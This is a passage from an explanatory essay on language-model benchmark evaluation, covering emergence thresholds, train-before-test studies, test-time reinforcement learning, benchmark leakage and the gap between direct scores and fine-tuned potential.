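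### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the small model already had, in which case the model's original score was too low. Or it might teach the ability, speeding up a change that would otherwise have needed more pretraining. In that case, the original score was right, and the jump between small and large models as released was real.

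The case that training on the task reveals existing knowledge, rather than adding it, is strongest on MMLU. This training is too brief to teach much of the law or medicine that MMLU covers. The smoother rise in the cloze format also suggests that small models know more than their multiple-choice scores indicate.

An experiment on the inner workings of models offers some further support. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. A model typically went from failure to success within a short stretch of training. The researchers then examined the models' attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They copied these patterns from the first successful checkpoint into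 the checkpoint just before it. With the patterns of 16 attention heads (the components that compute them) copied, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could.

The model therefore already had most of what it needed, but it still had to learn the attention patterns. The experiment shows that the missing piece can be small. However, the researchers changed the patterns directly, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning supplies the same piece.

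On GSM8K, there is a stronger case that training on the task teaches models to solve the problems. The mathematics training is extensive enough to teach methods as well as the form of an answer. GSM8K is also not multiple choice, so it has no cloze version to show whether the small models could already solve the problems. More generally, small models still fail even though ordinary prompts include a few solved examples. When Snell and colleagues tried other ways of shifting the threshold, they found that changing the model's parameters was important.

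In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an interpretation of Snell and colleagues' result that fits this reading. They suggest that small models may have the capacity to learn a task but see too few examples of it in pretraining.

Research on how models store facts makes it harder to distinguish revealing knowledge from teaching it. Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of components that a model needs to recall one fact in one format. For countries' official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. If a model stores a fact partly by format, training on multiple-choice questions may have to teach the model a new way to retrieve a fact it can already recall in another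 format. On MMLU, most of the effect of training on the task still seems to come from revealing what the model already knows. On GSM8K, the experiments don't establish how much is revealed and how much is taught.

### Evidence for real thresholds

Too little training on the task may not fully explain some thresholds. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks during training. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the other eight benchmarks, they improved from the start.

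One of those eight, the reading test RACE, is a problem for the format explanation. It also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, so its scores should have stayed flat too if the format were the only obstacle. Du and colleagues think the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE provides an article to answer from. Format and difficulty may both matter on MMLU.

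A threshold can be real and still depend on the training data, however, so the value of 2.2 is not a fixed property of the task. Snell and colleagues also plotted scores against loss, and fine-tuning moved their thresholds to models with a higher loss. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability is only a correlation. They also describe an experiment by Gu and others (a different team from that of *OLMES*), who mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The critical share was lower for larger models.

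The structure of the model sets a firmer limit. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied questions that require a chain of look-ups, such as "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob. Where does Charlie live?" A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can combine only information that earlier layers have made available. Under simplifying assumptions, each layer can at most triple the amount of the chain gathered in one place, so a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers. For five steps this is log₃(10) ≈ 2.1, so a model needs at least three layers to answer directly, however much it trains on the task.

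Muşat presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It shows that a real threshold is possible, but the minimum number of layers is too low to explain the jumps on MMLU. Even Pythia 70M has six layers, which by this formula could be enough for a chain of 364 steps. The paper's training experiments also show that enough layers do not guarantee success. None of the 64 models learned the task when they had to produce only the end of a three-step chain, although some had eight layers. They learned such chains only when training also rewarded the intermediate steps.

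A jump can also appear because researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested the models on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that largely succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

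Suppose successful models score 80%, failed ones score 0%, and the share of successes at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 16% to 32%, 48% and 64%. A researcher who trains one model at each size might see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. The jump between the second and third models would be real, but the size at which it occurred would depend partly on luck. Models in the addition experiment still needed a minimum size to succeed. The first successful models had three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, two attention heads per layer. Successes became the majority only at larger sizes.

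Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues took a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. The outcome depended on the share of practice questions:

| Share of practice questions | Result across the 80 copies |
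|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| above 20% | all around chance or better |

A score near 0% is worse than guessing and means that the model did not produce a valid choice. The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric did not cause it. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B needed less practice, and with 10% all of its copies scored around chance or better. Extra size and extra practice therefore had much the same effect on whether a model learned the format, which helps explain why a small model with enough practice can pass a threshold that otherwise only larger models reach.

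## Should every model be trained on a benchmark's task before it is tested?

Whether to train every model on the task first depends on what the score is for. A developer choosing a model to build on needs to know how well it can perform once adapted, and a score taken after training on the task shows this. Someone who will use the model as released needs its score without that training. Models can compare quite differently on the two scores.

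### How the comparisons change

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three model families whose pretraining data probably contained very different amounts of task material. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a collection of curated datasets that is unlikely to include much. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which may include more, and Alibaba deliberately added instruction data to Qwen 1.5's pretraining data. As released, Qwen 1.5 looked best at every level of compute. The Pythia models all scored about as well as guessing, so it was unclear whether the larger ones were any better. After every model was trained on the task before testing, the three families followed similar curves, and none did better than expected for its compute.

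The average model also moved 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU in the rankings of all 56 base models, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. Some of these moves may mean little, since models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places.

Train-before-test also cut the newer models' apparent gain in accuracy per unit of compute to about a sixth of its original size, but those models were still smaller and cheaper to run. Their developers had trained small models on far more text than the usual formulas recommend for a given amount of compute. Those formulas would predict some loss of accuracy, yet Llama 3 8B performed about as well as the much larger Llama 2 70B.

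Training on the test task may distort comparisons of training datasets, as it does comparisons of models. Researchers often call a dataset high-quality if models trained on it score well on benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline, the best dataset in one competition, came from a filter that used a popular fine-tuning dataset as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such datasets may do well partly because they contain more material resembling the tests.

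### Do benchmarks agree on which model is better?

If direct scores partly reflect which exercises each developer included in training, different benchmarks should rank the same models differently, and giving every model the same preparation should make the rankings agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

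They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 in direct evaluation and 0.76 after train-before-test. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders on average before training, and 12% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It also rose between benchmarks that are supposed to test the same skill. For example, τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

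Putting five solved examples in the prompt, which is common and takes much less compute than training, raised the average only to 0.61. Random noise doesn't seem to explain the improvement from training either. When the researchers treated models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, a version of τ that allows for ties still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

The researchers also tested how many separate factors are needed to explain the scores. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation in a large table. If one factor explained everything, each model's scores on all 24 benchmarks could be worked out from a single number. The largest factor explained 70% of the variation in direct scores and 86% after train-before-test. Models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on this factor.

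The agreement between rankings after fine-tuning reflects something already present in the base models, so it isn't only a result of fine-tuning making models more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They took the text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and scientific abstracts, all from 2025, after the models' release. For base models, perplexity *before* fine-tuning predicted the rankings after it well, with an average τ of 0.78. The prediction was much weaker for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting general text while improving its benchmark scores.

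Much of what the rankings agree on, however, is that bigger models are better. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was lower:

| Parameters | τ, direct evaluation | τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
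| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Training improved agreement in every group, but a τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks still rank more than a third of model pairs in opposite orders. People often choose between models of about the same size, which cost about the same to run. When they do, a good result on one benchmark, even after training, is only a weak guide to results on another.

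The choice of benchmarks may also have made the method look somewhat better. The researchers dropped five because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning, and leaving out tests on which a method had trouble makes it look more reliable. They dropped a sixth, Paws-EN, because its ranking of the models under direct evaluation ran opposite to almost all the others, probably owing to an odd prompt. Dropping it should have raised the average agreement in direct evaluation, which would make the method's advantage look smaller. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

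### Training on the questions without the answers

Ordinary train-before-test needs a suitable training set, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use reinforcement learning instead, in which a model produces responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

They start with a single question whose answer they know, and reward the responses that reach it. This gives the model some idea of what the task requires. They then train on the benchmark's own questions without using the answers. The model responds to each question 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose 14 responses to the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips give the right answer, 72, while ten give 48 and eight give various other numbers. The 14 responses earn the reward because 72 is the most common answer.

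The known answer at the start can be essential. When Wang and Heckel left it out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, on a medical diagnosis benchmark, the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. Always giving the same diagnosis guarantees a majority, and therefore a reward, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

The main experiment concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Several teams had tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model, and in the published results their versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models with the same reinforcement learning, this gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions.

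The models that DeepSeek had distilled, or tuned on responses written by a stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel therefore think that distillation can add lasting reasoning ability, not just familiarity with the task. The lead also suggests that their method doesn't erase every difference between models.

The published scores came from different papers, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the 27 points. A comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives an idea of how much this matters. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the results were:

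| | Published score | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Tuned version | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Lead of the tuned version | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The tuned version did worse after the extra training than in its original paper, perhaps because the test conditions differed. But most of the drop in its lead over the base model, about 40 of 44 points, came from the base model's improvement.

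This improvement may not come only from familiarity with the task. In the clips example, the model was right in 14 of 32 responses, or 44% of the time. If training teaches it to always give its most common answer, which was the right one, its score on that question rises to 100%. The model would be more consistent, which is useful, but it wouldn't necessarily have learned a new format or any new mathematics. The experiment is stronger evidence that the base model could already find many of the right answers than that it was merely unfamiliar with the test.

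The method trains models on the test questions, which could let them memorise the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, trained models on 250 questions and tested them on the other 250. The models did almost as well on the unseen half, so they had not just memorised answers to particular questions. Both halves come from the same benchmark, however, so this check can't show whether the improvement carries over to different kinds of mathematics.

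Ordinary fine-tuning also has a weakness, which is that the result depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller version of the same base model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Their own method starts from a single question, and switching among three such questions changed accuracy by less than one point. The comparison is a little uneven, since the four datasets differ from each other more than the three questions do. Still, a 16-point range is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models, so anyone who publishes scores after fine-tuning needs to specify the training data.

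### Potential or performance?

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting a model's potential, meaning the score it can reach after training on the task, alongside its direct score. Researchers already measured potential in the 2010s, when they normally trained every language model on the same examples before comparing them, because the models could do little with a task without that training. After GPT-3, they mostly switched to putting a few examples in the prompt, which was simpler.

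Direct scores can seriously underestimate what a model could do after adaptation. On the medical benchmark, Gemma 3 1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, before Wang and Heckel's training and 42.3% after it. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors after training. These results would be useful to a hospital that planned to adapt a model. But the higher scores don't measure how the models perform as released, and they don't show how the models would do in practice, because the test supplied all the patient's information at once, while a doctor usually has to decide which examinations to order.

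The same distinction matters for safety. If anyone can download and fine-tune a model, a low direct score is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model is available only through a company's service, the direct score is closer to what most users can get from it, though good prompting may still bring out more.

Potential also depends on how much training the evaluator provides. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tunes different base models on the same data and measures how many points each gains with every tenfold increase in examples. A model that starts behind but learns faster can overtake. Suppose model A gains 5 points with each tenfold increase and model B gains 10:

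| Fine-tuning examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Model B | 44% | 54% | 64% |

Model A scores higher after training on 10,000 examples, but model B scores higher after 100,000. An evaluator who picks one amount of training will report only one of these rankings, though both are equally correct. To reach 60%, A needs 100,000 examples and B needs about 40,000, so B is the better choice for someone who has plenty of data and wants to reach that score with less training.

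### Where the method doesn't work yet

Training models before testing them takes far more computing than testing alone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and about 400 to evaluate them. In a test with a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that ordinary fine-tuning and testing took 32 times as long as direct evaluation, while their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save money by running fewer benchmarks, since different benchmarks' rankings agree more after training. That makes sense for models of very different sizes, but the rankings of similar-sized models agree only weakly, which suggests that evaluators would still need several benchmarks to compare them.

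A harder problem is that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. None of the three studies tested the leading commercial systems, so their results don't show how much of those systems' benchmark scores comes from training on the test task. Even with open models, a developer may own task-specific training material that nobody else can obtain, and evaluators then couldn't prepare the other models equally.

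For very large open models, a test that needs less compute may help. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests base models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters without fine-tuning them. It measures how often a model gives a better response a higher probability than a worse one, and compares this with the benchmark scores of the model's instruction-tuned version. This comparison is less controlled than train-before-test because developers tune their models differently.

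The method also mostly can't be used on code or on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a majority vote among them doesn't work well. Wang and Heckel also left out the version of the medical benchmark in which a model has to request examinations step by step. These gaps matter because companies increasingly sell models for this kind of work.

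Train-before-test also does not correct for leaked answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Training the other models on similar exercises would not give them those answers, so models that had memorized them could keep their advantage. The same paper describes MaxxBench, a study by Lo and Lo, in which strong scores on familiar tasks dropped sharply after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Such changes can reveal narrow preparation without any fine-tuning, so they may be more practical for testing closed models.

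### Equal scores don't mean that progress has stopped

Train-before-test removed most of the newer models' lead at equal compute. That comparison deliberately excludes gains from extra compute. Scores after training still rise with compute, and developers have kept using more of it, so the best models can improve quickly even if models of equal compute do not.

Better test preparation also can't explain some of what the latest systems have done. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard technique provides, so no fast method is likely to exist. The proof comes with a version in the proof language Lean, which a computer can check.

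In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She called the central construction "completely new" and unlike the ones researchers had been using. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own while the AI proof was still a rumour.

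A small model can gain many points on MMLU by learning to answer with a letter. No comparable gain was possible here, because the task was to find an argument that no one had found before. Extensive training on mathematics very likely helped, but we can't tell from the proof how much of the result was due to that training, to extra compute or to better methods.
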